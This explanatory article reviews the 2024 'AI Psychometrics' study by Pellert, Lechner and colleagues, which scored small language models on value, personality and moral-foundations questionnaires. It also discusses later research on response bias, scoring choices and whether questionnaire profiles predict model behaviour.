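# What Clemens Lechner and coauthors found about the values and moral foundations of language models

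## The 2024 study and how it made models answer questionnaires

Psychologists measure personality, values and moral outlook mostly with questionnaires. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave several questionnaires meant for people to a handful of language models and scored the answers much as they would have scored a person's. The models differed in the values they stressed, although most scored low on most values. They also put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. The group attributes these leanings to the human-written text the models learn from.

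The lead author is Max Pellert, then an assistant professor at the University of Mannheim. The others are Clemens Lechner, Claudia Wagner, Beatrice Rammstedt and Markus Strohmaier. Lechner, a psychologist who studies how people differ in personality, values and skills, led the scale development team at GESIS, a German social science institute, at the time. The team runs an open collection of more than 300 measurement instruments. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, a 2025 follow-up by Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, lists Lechner at a company, Jam Technologies GmbH. In 2024 Lechner also validated a short values questionnaire with three coauthors, including the psychologist whose theory of values Pellert's group relied on. An earlier paper by Lechner dealt with acquiescent responding, the habit of agreeing with an item whatever its content,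 and a model's scores could have a response bias of this kind too.

### What the group set out to do

Researchers had given psychological tests to computer programs before, but nearly always tests of ability. In 1964 Thomas Evans described a program that solved geometric analogy problems from an intelligence test, and in 1973 Allen Newell suggested building a single program that could take a whole standard intelligence test. Pellert and colleagues wanted to use the part of psychometrics that deals with personality, values, attitudes and beliefs, because companies use language models to screen job applications, flag toxic posts and run chatbots, and a slant in the model could affect the people involved.

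Others had already asked models moral questions directly, such as whether one should kill people. Lechner and his coauthors consider this less standardised and systematic than using an established inventory, a questionnaire whose items researchers score together to measure one or more characteristics. An inventory comes with scoring rules and usually with data on how people answer it.

The group is careful about what a score means. It speaks of traits "metaphorically", says that models exhibit "or, more precisely, mimic" them, and calls the models "mere prediction machines". The title of the University of Mannheim's press release, *Study Shows that Language-Based AI Models Have Hidden Morals and Values* (2024), does not include these qualifications.

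The study gave the models five questionnaires. Two of them, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 28-item questionnaire on "dark" traits such as narcissism, covered personality. On the Big Five Inventory, the English-language models had surprisingly similar scores, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism. A third questionnaire covered beliefs about gender and sex. The last two covered values and morals, and interpreting their scores requires understanding the theory behind each.

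### The values questionnaire

The theory of basic values is the work of Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Schwartz, in *Understanding values*, describes values as desirable goals that hold across situations and that people use as standards for judging actions, policies and each other. A person's values form an order of priority, and it is the order that guides action, since almost any choice serves some values at the expense of others. Schwartz distinguishes ten:

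| Basic value | What it aims at | Part of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
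| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Keeping to rules, not upsetting others | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism in the last row is also a neighbour of self-direction in the first. (Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside.) The same act can serve neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. In human data, people who score high on a value tend to score high on its neighbours and lower on its opposites. Detecting this pattern of correlations requires many respondents. The 2024 study had six English-language models, so it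 could report each model's scores but could hardly test whether models as a population reproduce the circle.

The group measured values with the Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), which consists of 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, such as "It is important to her to form her views independently." Respondents are told to "think about how much that person is or is not like you" and answer on a six-point scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The group ran both the male-pronoun and female-pronoun versions, reasoning that a change in a model's scores with the pronoun alone would indicate gender bias.

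The 57 portraits measure 19 values, with three portraits for each, because Schwartz and coauthors later divided the theory's circle of values more finely. Universalism, for example, became three values: concern for other people, concern for nature, and tolerance. Researchers average the three answers for each value and can then combine the 19 results into the older ten values, as the group did when it reported its findings. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people in 32 language versions. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of cultural groups, and two more in most.

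One scoring step, called centring, matters a good deal for models. People use rating scales differently, and some give high ratings to everything, so value researchers often subtract a respondent's average answer from each of that respondent's scores. Someone who answers 5 to everything except a 6 for security then gets the same profile as someone who answers 2 to everything except a 3 for security. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), sets out which analyses call for centring. The practice is conventional but has critics, and *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* reports results with and without it.

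Pellert and colleagues do not mention centring in the running text of their article. Their remark that most models scored low on most values suggests that they used raw scores, since centred scores average zero for each respondent. If so, a model's overall level on the chart may reflect how it uses the response scale more than its values in Schwartz's sense. The differences among a model's ten scores are closer to what Schwartz's theory describes.

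### The moral questionnaire

Moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others, holds that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, which people weigh differently. The version behind the questionnaire has five: care (whether someone is suffering), fairness (whether someone is cheating or denying others their rights), loyalty to the in-group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers disgust, degradation and the sacred. The theory became well known for the finding that, in American samples, liberals base their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly. Researchers therefore associate loyalty, authority and purity with conservative views.

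The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ, measures how strongly a respondent endorses each foundation. The standard form has 30 scored items, six per foundation, split into two halves. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to their judgments of right and wrong. The scale runs from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that all children need to learn respect for authority, from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The score for each foundation is the average of its six items.

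The group compared the models' MFQ scores with the averages that the questionnaire's developers had published for politically moderate Americans. The article includes no human comparison for the value results, which show only how the models differ from each other and between the two pronoun versions.

### From a sentence to a score

The group considered three ways to have a language model fill in a questionnaire. Masked-language prediction blanks out a word in a sentence and records which words the model would put there. Next-word prediction lets the model continue a text that contains the question, which is roughly what happens when someone asks a chatbot. The group chose the third, zero-shot classification, in which a model sorts text into categories that it never saw in training.

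The sorting relies on natural language inference, a standard task in language research in which a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "Nobody is playing anything", and leaves open whether the man is a professional. A model trained on this task gives a probability for each of the three labels. The group treated the probability that the second sentence follows, called the entailment score, as the model's answer.

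The procedure goes like this:

1. The researchers give the model one questionnaire item as the first sentence.
2. They give it one of the verbal response options, such as "very much like me", as the possible conclusion.
3. The model returns an entailment score. Repeating this for every option produces a distribution over the whole response scale.
4. The researchers turn the distributions into scale scores with the inventory's own scoring rules.

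In the main text, the group does not give the exact template that joins an item to a response option or the rule that turns six entailment scores into one answer. It refers readers to an appendix and a code repository for details of the procedure. The example below therefore assumes a simple version of both, and all its numbers are invented. It uses the portrait about forming one's views independently. The four middle response labels follow *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, and other English versions word them slightly differently.

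| Response option | Scale point | Entailment score (invented) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not like me at all | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Not like me | 2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Kind of like me | 3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Somewhat like me | 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Like me | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Very much like me | 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The six scores add up to 2.00, because the model judges each option separately. Dividing each by 2.00 gives shares that add up to 1. The item score is then the average scale point, weighted by share:

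(1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.08) + (3 × 0.12) + (4 × 0.20) + (5 × 0.25) + (6 × 0.30) = 4.42

If the other two portraits for independence of thought scored 3.90 and 4.10, the model's score for that value would be the average of the three, 4.14.

An equally defensible rule would take the option with the highest entailment score, which would change the answer to this item from 4.42 to 6. Under the weighted rule, a model that gave all six options equal scores would get 3.5 on every item. On a chart it would look like a person of moderate views, even though the content of the items had made no difference to its answers. Pellert and colleagues explain low value scores by saying that the models put higher probabilities on the lower end of the scale. That is consistent with a weighted rule but doesn't prove that the study used one.

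With this method, the same model and sentences always give the same scores, so anyone can repeat the measurement. The model takes the items one by one, so earlier answers can't influence later ones, as they can with a person or in a long chat. The researchers did not tell the models that the response options have an order, but the example distributions still looked orderly, without peaks at both "totally agree" and "totally disagree". The group took this as first evidence that the answers are not obviously inconsistent and asked for further study. That request is reasonable, because a distribution with a single peak can still be in the wrong place.

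It is less clear what an entailment score measures here. A person who reads the portrait compares "her" with themselves, but the sentence contains no information about "me". Strictly speaking, none of the six options follows from it, and the correct verdict on a template like the one above would always be "neither". The scores vary anyway, presumably because they reflect which response label goes best with the sentence, given the associations the model has learned. This may still be informative about the model (associations are much of what the group was looking for), but it is quite different from a respondent's report about itself.

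The first half of the MFQ fits the format even less well. The item "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is a fragment, so nothing can follow from it until someone rewrites it as a statement. The group does not explain in the running text how it phrased these items for the models.

### Which models, and why no GPT

Six models answered in English: XLM-RoBERTa, DistilRoBERTa, DeBERTa, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, BART and DistilBART. The first four belong to the family of BERT, a model that Google introduced in 2018. A BERT-type model reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words; it is not built to write text. BART combines a component of this kind with one that generates text, as GPT models do. "Distil" in a name marks a smaller version of another model. Two of the multilingual models also answered the Big Five Inventory in German, as did a German model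 called GBERT.

Such models can't judge entailment straight after their initial training. Developers first have to tune them on pairs of sentences with human labels. The group cites four public collections of such pairs:

- SNLI, a large set of everyday English sentences
- MultiNLI, which covers a range of written and spoken genres
- Adversarial NLI, for which people deliberately wrote pairs that would fool a model
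- XNLI, which extends the task to other languages

The main text does not specify which collection was used to tune which model. That information would help because tuning affects how a model treats a phrase like "not like me", so two models could get different value profiles solely because they were tuned on different collections.

Pellert and colleagues left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the most prominent models of the time, partly because the outputs of generative models are partly random, so the same question can get different answers, and are sensitive to the order of examples in the prompt. They also objected that outsiders could use these models only through a company's interface, where the company might filter or correct outputs without documenting it. A researcher could then not be sure which version had answered, and others could not repeat the test on the same one. With open models,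 anyone can download the exact version and run the study again for free.

The argument about access is the stronger of the two, but it applies only to closed models. Generative models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2, already existed, and researchers can deal with randomness by averaging over repeated answers or switching it off. The group got a clean, repeatable measurement, but from models that few members of the public had ever talked to.

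The commonly used versions of the six models have between about 80 million and 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. In 2025 Pellert and colleagues described a model with 7.11 billion parameters as being of "only moderate size". The chat models of 2026 are far larger than the six and, unlike them, write text, follow instructions and hold conversations. Their developers also train them at length on how to respond, including to moral questions. The six models had no such training. The study's scores describe small sentence classifiers, so anyone who wants to know the profile of a current chat model has to test that model.

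## Values: how the models differed from one another

Pellert and colleagues present each model's ten value scores as a radar chart, a ten-cornered shape that reaches further out where a score is higher. They describe the charts in words without giving the scores as numbers, so the comparison between models stays rough:

| Model | What the group reports |
|---|---|
| Multilingual DeBERTa | Little difference between the ten values |
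| BART | To some extent the same |
| DistilRoBERTa | Relatively low on everything except hedonism, stimulation and, to some extent, benevolence |
| DeBERTa | High on achievement |
| XLM-RoBERTa and DistilBART | More difference between the values, but the group singles none out |

Most models scored low on most values, so their profiles differ mainly in the values that scored higher. Even closely related models had different profiles. DeBERTa scored markedly higher on achievement than on other values, while its multilingual version scored nearly the same on all of them. DistilBART's scores varied more across values than BART's did.

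DistilRoBERTa's three peaks, stimulation, hedonism and benevolence, only partly fit Schwartz's theory. Stimulation and hedonism are neighbours on the circle of values, so it makes sense for them to rise together, but benevolence is roughly opposite hedonism. The personality results are also mixed. DistilRoBERTa had a higher openness score than the other English-language models, which fits with stimulation, but its high narcissism score is hard to square with benevolence. This is a reason not to read the three peaks as a coherent character, though one odd profile isn't evidence against the theory, since plenty of people love pleasure and also look after their friends.

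### The same portraits with "he" and "she"

The group checks for gender bias by comparing each model's scores on the male and female versions of the questionnaire, which were written so that people can read about someone of their own gender. The portraits differ only in their pronouns and the scoring involves no randomness, so any gap between a model's two scores must come from the pronouns.

Pellert and colleagues found some gaps, which "mostly appear small". The largest was in DeBERTa, whose achievement score was noticeably higher in the "he" version. The group names no other value when discussing these gaps.

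In its press release of January 2024, the University of Mannheim made a stronger claim, that some models reproduce gender prejudices. It said they emphasise achievement if the person is male, while security and tradition are "dominating" for women. It didn't mention that the differences were mostly small. BlueSky Education, a public relations agency, put out another release for Mannheim Business School, in which security alone is "most dominant" for women and tradition is omitted.

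This wording is hard to reconcile with the article. If a model's "he" and "she" shapes nearly coincide, they have nearly the same peaks, so achievement can't dominate one and security the other unless the scores are so close that a tiny shift reorders them. Perhaps the press offices used "dominating" wrongly and meant only that security and tradition scored slightly higher with "she" than with "he", which would be compatible with the article.

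The gender claim comes from the press office, not from Lechner. In the release, Lechner says that, much as psychologists measure personality, values and morals in people, "we can have LLMs answer questionnaires and compare their answers". The English text lacks a closing quotation mark, so a reader could attribute the sentences that follow to Lechner too. In the German original, the University of Mannheim's *Studie zeigt*, the quotation ends after this statement. The next sentence, which says this makes detailed profiles of the models possible, uses the German verb form for reported speech, so it still passes on Lechner's view. The sentences about men and women don't use that form.

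Even the DeBERTa result needs some care. Six models and ten values make 60 comparisons, and the largest of 60 gaps will tend to look noticeable whatever caused it. The achievement score is based on only three portraits. Repeating the test would give exactly the same gap, but the gap could still be an accident of wording, since small changes to a text can change a model's answers for no interesting reason. A useful control would have been to change an irrelevant word in each portrait and see how much the scores changed.

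It is also unclear what the gap means. DeBERTa gave higher probabilities to the "like me" end of the scale when the person in an achievement portrait was a "he". Each of these portraits already describes someone who cares about success, so the gap is not an estimate of how ambitious men are. Pellert warned in the release that a prejudiced model could affect the assessment of job applicants. The worry is reasonable, but the study didn't test it. A direct test would have a model rate the same application under a man's name and a woman's name.

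### What a low score means

A model's raw scores depend partly on how it uses the response scale, so low scores on most values don't necessarily mean that it cares about little. The invented example below shows three models' scores for four values, first raw and then centred on each model's own average.

| Value | A, raw | B, raw | C, raw | A, centred | B, centred | C, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
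| Achievement | 2.9 | 4.9 | 2.2 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Benevolence | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Security | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Tradition | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Average | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After centring, A and B have identical priorities, and C has hardly any. On a chart of raw scores, A and C look like the similar pair because both are small shapes and B is a large one.

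*Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes an alternative to centring, which is to enter each respondent's average answer as a control variable in the statistical analysis. This needs many more respondents than the six in the 2024 study, so centring was the practical option.

Pellert and colleagues probably charted raw scores, but centring would preserve some of their results. DistilRoBERTa's peaks would remain because they are comparisons within one model, and multilingual DeBERTa's even profile would also remain. The generally low level of scores would disappear. DeBERTa's gender gap would remain in full only if the "he" version raised achievement specifically. If "he" raised all ten scores a little, centring would remove that part of the gap.

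### How much of the difference between models is response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated how much of the difference between models comes from response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. Their June 2026 study covered 56 instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests as a chat assistant does. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The models took a 300-item personality inventory and 24 measures of risk-taking, and the researchers compared their answers with those of large human samples.

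The method relies on items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent with a bias toward "yes" agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues write this as

answer = *m* + *k*(*T* − *m*) + *b* + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *T* is the respondent's trait, *b* is the respondent's bias, and *k* is +1 for an item that counts toward the trait and −1 for one that counts against it. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item apart, and the bias moves them together. The researchers therefore took each respondent's average answer to each kind of item and correlated the two averages across respondents. A negative correlation means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive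 one that they differ mainly in bias.

The correlations on the five personality traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents that isn't noise, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, that gives (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, for models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, for people. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90% of this variation for models and 9 to 16% for people.

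Five models had answered every item with the same number. Excluding them lowered the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies that the share of bias was roughly 78 to 87%. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The proprietary models did better, but even the profiles of leading models from spring 2026 shifted substantially depending on which kind of item the researchers used. The bias pushed some models toward high answers and others toward low ones.

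This matters for the value profiles because the PVQ-RR has no reversed items. Every portrait describes someone to whom something is important, so *k* is always +1 and a model's raw score for a value is its trait plus its bias. Good agreement among the items wouldn't distinguish the two. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' answers agreed very well on instruments with few or no reversed items, but that the agreement fell to about zero on balanced instruments.

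In principle, centring solves the problem, provided the bias is equally strong for every portrait. If a model's score for value *v* is *T*ᵥ + *b*, where *T*ᵥ is the trait and *b* is the bias, its average over all values is the average trait plus *b*, so subtracting that average from each score removes *b*. Centring also removes any real difference in how much two models value things overall, but this is a small loss because Schwartz's theory is about the order of a person's values.

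Applying the June 2026 result to the 2024 profiles is an inference. Meyer and colleagues used no value questionnaire and say that domains other than personality and risk remain untested. Their models also answered by giving a number or choosing an option, whereas Pellert's group read entailment scores from much smaller models that weren't trained as assistants. Some of these differences may not matter much, because the link between reversed items and agreement held in all ten variants of the procedure, including those in which the researchers read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. An entailment score is a different kind of probability, though. Bias toward one end of the scale could plausibly explain the low overall level in 2024 and the nearly even profiles of multilingual DeBERTa and BART. It can't easily explain DistilRoBERTa's peaks, because a constant bias would shift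 all ten values alike.

### What happened when chat models took value questionnaires

Since 2024, value questionnaires have become a common way to profile chat models. Meyer and colleagues note that researchers have used them to argue, for instance, that the models have Western-centred values. In their 2025 review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues write that studies that simply administer a questionnaire and report the scores "offer limited scientific value". They want researchers also to check whether the scores hold when the prompt changes and whether the items group together as the theory predicts. Pellert and colleagues called their 2024 study a demonstration, and by this standard it is one.

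In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on values, personality, well-being and other subjects, and calculated one summary score per questionnaire for each model. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in these scores. One would not expect such different questionnaires to overlap so heavily in people.

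Models at one end of this dimension agreed more with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less with statements that make the respondent look good. This description is only partial, because six properties of the items, as rated by human judges, explained 22.1% of the variation in how closely each item was tied to the dimension. Models at the opposite end agreed more with some items, including ones about loneliness, so the dimension isn't simply a tendency to agree with every statement. Plisiecki and colleagues don't isolate its effect on value scores, but the effect could differ between values. A portrait of someone who wants to enjoy life presupposes experience more than a portrait of someone who obeys rules does. A model's tendency to claim experiences could therefore raise its hedonism score relative to its conformity score, and centring would not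 remove the difference.

These results don't establish whether a model's value profile predicts what it writes to users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, using eight open chat models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. The researchers first gave the models two older versions of the portrait questionnaire, with 40 and 21 items. They presented the scale in both directions and averaged the results to offset any effect of option order.

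For the comparison with replies, Song and colleagues used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five prepared replies. In earlier work on this dataset, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in the 21-item questionnaire. A reply counted as related to a value, such as security, if its ratings correlated strongly enough with people's scores on that value. Song and colleagues calculated how probable each reply was for each model and averaged the results by value. This produced a second ranking of the ten values for each model.

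The two questionnaires ranked the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The ranking from the replies correlated with the questionnaire rankings at only 0.31 and 0.28. These correlations varied a lot between models. With the 40-item version, the correlation was 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model. Agreement was better on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, so the methods may agree more on a model's leading values than on the rest.

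Song and colleagues think the questionnaires agree with each other because their items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can respond to the topic in whatever way its training favours. In the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure accounted for 20 to 72% of the variation in a model's answers. In the replies, it accounted for 2 to 7%, and randomly assigned labels would be expected to account for about 4%. Instructions to answer as an elderly or right-wing person moved the questionnaire scores toward those of real people in these groups, but changed the probabilities of the replies inconsistently.

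The figures for the replies could also mean that the replies are a poor test of the questionnaire profiles. About 46 people rated each reply, and a reply was linked to a value if the two had a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction. With 46 people, a correlation that large occurs by chance about 4% of the time. If the makers of the dataset checked all 520 replies against all ten values, they made 5,200 comparisons, and about 220 would pass by chance. Only 284 replies were linked to any value, so many of the links may be accidental. Labels that noisy would make the correlations weak even for a model whose questionnaire answers described its replies well. The results are therefore better read as failing to confirm the questionnaire profiles than as proving them wrong.

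## Moral foundations: how the models compared with people and with behaviour

On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), the models that Pellert and colleagues tested scored higher on authority, in-group loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do. The researchers noted that people who stress these three foundations usually hold conservative views, and suggested that the morals a model learns from text may differ considerably from the morals people hold.

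The group doesn't say in the text which models differed most from the Americans, or how the models scored on care and fairness. Those two scores matter because American conservatives stand out in surveys for weighing all five foundations fairly evenly. But a model can also produce an even profile without any moral leaning, by giving much the same answer to every item.

Averages from Norway show how easily this could happen. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared models with 1,282 Norwegians. On the usual scale of 0 to 5, the Norwegians averaged about 3.5 on care and fairness, 2.6 on loyalty, 2.7 on authority and 2.3 on purity. A model that ignored the content of the items and scored 3.5 on all of them would match the Norwegians on care and fairness and exceed them by 0.8 to 1.2 points on the other three foundations,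 which is the lean that the 2024 study describes.

The MFQ has no reversed items that would expose a response bias like this, but it does include two unscored check items. One asks how relevant a person's ability at maths is to right and wrong, and a respondent who calls it very relevant probably isn't reading the questions. Pellert's group doesn't report in the text how its models answered these items.

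Another result makes response bias a less complete explanation. On the questionnaire about gender and sex, all the models' answers emphasised that people of the same sex are alike, and the models tended to disagree with statements such as "Nonbinary gender identities are valid." A constant tendency to answer toward one end of the scale can't easily produce both patterns. These answers also sound conservative, so the moral result isn't the only one that does.

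### Why the profile doesn't amount to conservative politics

People's moral concerns and political opinions tend to go together, so it is reasonable to guess that an American with a high purity score is conservative. The 2024 study didn't test whether the two also go together in models. The 18 items used to measure loyalty, authority and purity are about things like chastity, pride in one's country's history and obeying a commanding officer's orders, and none is about taxes, immigration or parties. A model could score high on all of these items and still favour left-wing policies when a user asks about policy.

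The models were compared only with political moderates from a single country, which also limits what the results show about the models' politics. Without scores for liberals and conservatives, it is unclear whether the models resembled conservatives or only differed from moderates in that direction.

The label would fit better if loyalty, authority and purity rose and fell together across models, as they do across people. The evidence is mixed. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that these three went together across developers' models, but that care and fairness did not form the matching pair that the theory predicts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a search of open models' internal activity for directions that correspond to each foundation. The directions showed no sign of splitting into these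 two groups, but the test was very weak because the foundations could be split in only ten ways, too few for any result to pass the usual threshold for significance.

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, had open models answer the MFQ repeatedly under different political personas. The answers varied a lot between repetitions and matched those of real people only weakly. The match was particularly poor for conservative personas.

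Pellert and colleagues called the result an initial observation and said that researchers should make it a priority to corroborate or refute it.

### What chat models have scored since

Chat models mostly don't share the conservative lean. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave the MFQ to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese and English. The models generally scored higher on fairness and care than on loyalty, authority and purity. This order alone doesn't show that a model is liberal, since the Norwegians also put care and fairness first, and Shao and colleagues had no human MFQ scores for comparison.

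Andersen and Dichas did compare their models with people, using answers from Norwegians. Their version of the questionnaire adds up six answers per foundation, so scores range from 6 to 36. Google's Gemma 4 scored about 6 points above the Norwegians on both care and fairness and close to them on the other three foundations, which is a difference in the liberal direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B also scored above the Norwegians on care and fairness, but it scored 26.7 on purity, compared with their 20.0.

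*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) reports a larger set of MFQ scores, from 15 chat models. The table compares these scores with the Norwegian averages on the 0-to-5 scale. The two studies used different languages and procedures, so small gaps mean little.

| Foundation | Norwegians | 15 chat models, average | GPT-4.1 Nano |
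|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.45 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
| Fairness | 3.50 | 4.41 | 3.95 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.53 | 3.65 |
| Authority | 2.67 | 2.55 | 3.13 |
| Purity | 2.33 | 1.95 | 3.52 |

On average, the chat models scored higher than the Norwegians only on care and fairness. Fourteen of the 15 models scored higher on both care and fairness than on any of the other three foundations. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 2.0 on care and 2.5 on purity.

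GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its series, scored higher than the Norwegians on every foundation, with by far the largest gaps on loyalty and purity. Its profile was close to that of the hypothetical model that scores 3.5 on every foundation. The full-size GPT-4.1 scored only 0.98 on purity. GPT-4o and its smaller version differed in the same way, but Google's two Gemini models differed in the opposite way. The six models of 2024 were probably much smaller than any of these, so it would not be surprising if their scores were even across the foundations.

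The best evidence on how models compare with Americans comes from a different test. Kirgis had 21 chat models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying answers in an exam, and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample. On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

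An older result agrees with the 2024 study. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marwa Abdulhai and coauthors found GPT-3's MFQ answers closest to conservatives' answers. This conservative lean may therefore have been fairly common in models from before the chat era. Recent models show only traces of it, such as the high purity scores of the Qwen3 models and the relatively high authority and purity scores of DeepSeek-V3.2.

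All of these profiles depend a good deal on how researchers ask:

- Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested failed the check items. Their flat answers still looked nearly human on average, so a plausible profile doesn't prove that a model took in the questions.
- For the two models that passed most securely, reversing the numbering of the scale roughly halved the measured distance from the Norwegians.
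- Switching from English to Chinese tended to raise the scores for purity, loyalty and authority and lower those for fairness, according to Shao and colleagues. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also reports that profiles change with the language, but advises caution about its own figures.
- Of the seven questionnaires that Shao and colleagues used, the MFQ had the scores that changed most between two versions of the instructions (although two months passed between the versions, and the companies may have changed the models).
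- After up to five attempts, the models in that study still gave no valid answer to 27% of the loyalty items and 22% of the purity items.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

Pellert and colleagues supposed that a model's traits could influence its behaviour when it screens job applicants, for example, but said that researchers still had to establish how. If traits don't influence behaviour, a model's moral profile is of little practical interest.

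Nunes and colleagues tested part of this on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model filled in the MFQ and rated 68 scenes of wrongdoing, up to 200 times. In people, MFQ scores explain 17 to 38% of the variation in such ratings. In the two models they explained between 1 and 10%, and the foundation whose score helped predict the ratings was usually not the relevant one. Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but the comparison is a bit unfair. Their human data come from people with different convictions, while one model's repeated answers differ mainly by chance. There is no strong reason to expect a model to rate impure acts more harshly when its purity score happens to be higher.

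A better design compares different models with one another. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) does this. Two of its four authors, Indira Sen and Markus Strohmaier, have also published with Lechner, and Strohmaier co-wrote the 2024 study. The paper tested 17 models with the MFQ, a sexism questionnaire and a racism questionnaire. Most of the models were open, with 1 to 123 billion parameters, and two were versions of Gemini.

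Jung and colleagues first examined reliability, meaning how consistent the answers stay when the questions change in ways that shouldn't matter. They reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, and ended the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. Averaging their published figures over the 17 models gives the following shares of unchanged answers:

| Change | MFQ | Sexism | Racism |
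|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 63% | 57% | 62% |
| Reversed answer order | 58% | 65% | 62% |
| Different punctuation | 88% | 92% | 89% |

Rewording and reversal look about equally harmful here, but Jung and colleagues judged them by different standards. Rewording also changes some people's answers, so to find out how many, they recruited 150 people in the United States and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. Most models were within the human range, and the few that fell below it did so on the racism questionnaire. Reversing the options, however, should change almost nothing, so 58% is poor. The figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a one-point move on the six-point scale counts as a changed answer, just as a move from one end to the other does.

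They then examined ecological validity, which is how well test scores agree with behaviour in realistic tasks. For morality, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event when the boss has deliberately left them out. Some dilemmas came from an existing collection and others from advice forums on Reddit. GPT-4o judged which action each piece of advice favoured, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with human judges 88% of the time. A model's score for a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which it recommended the action that fits that foundation.

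Models with high authority scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) didn't side with authority more often than other models when giving advice, which they would have done if the questionnaire worked. For all five foundations, the correlation between questionnaire scores and advice was negative or weakly positive. These results cover 16 models, because one other model couldn't follow the instructions for the advice task.

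This result is not conclusive evidence about the MFQ, for two reasons. The models sided with authority in 23 to 34% of the 60 dilemmas, a range of about seven dilemmas, so their advice varied too little to give the questionnaire much to predict. And with 16 models, a correlation below roughly 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance.

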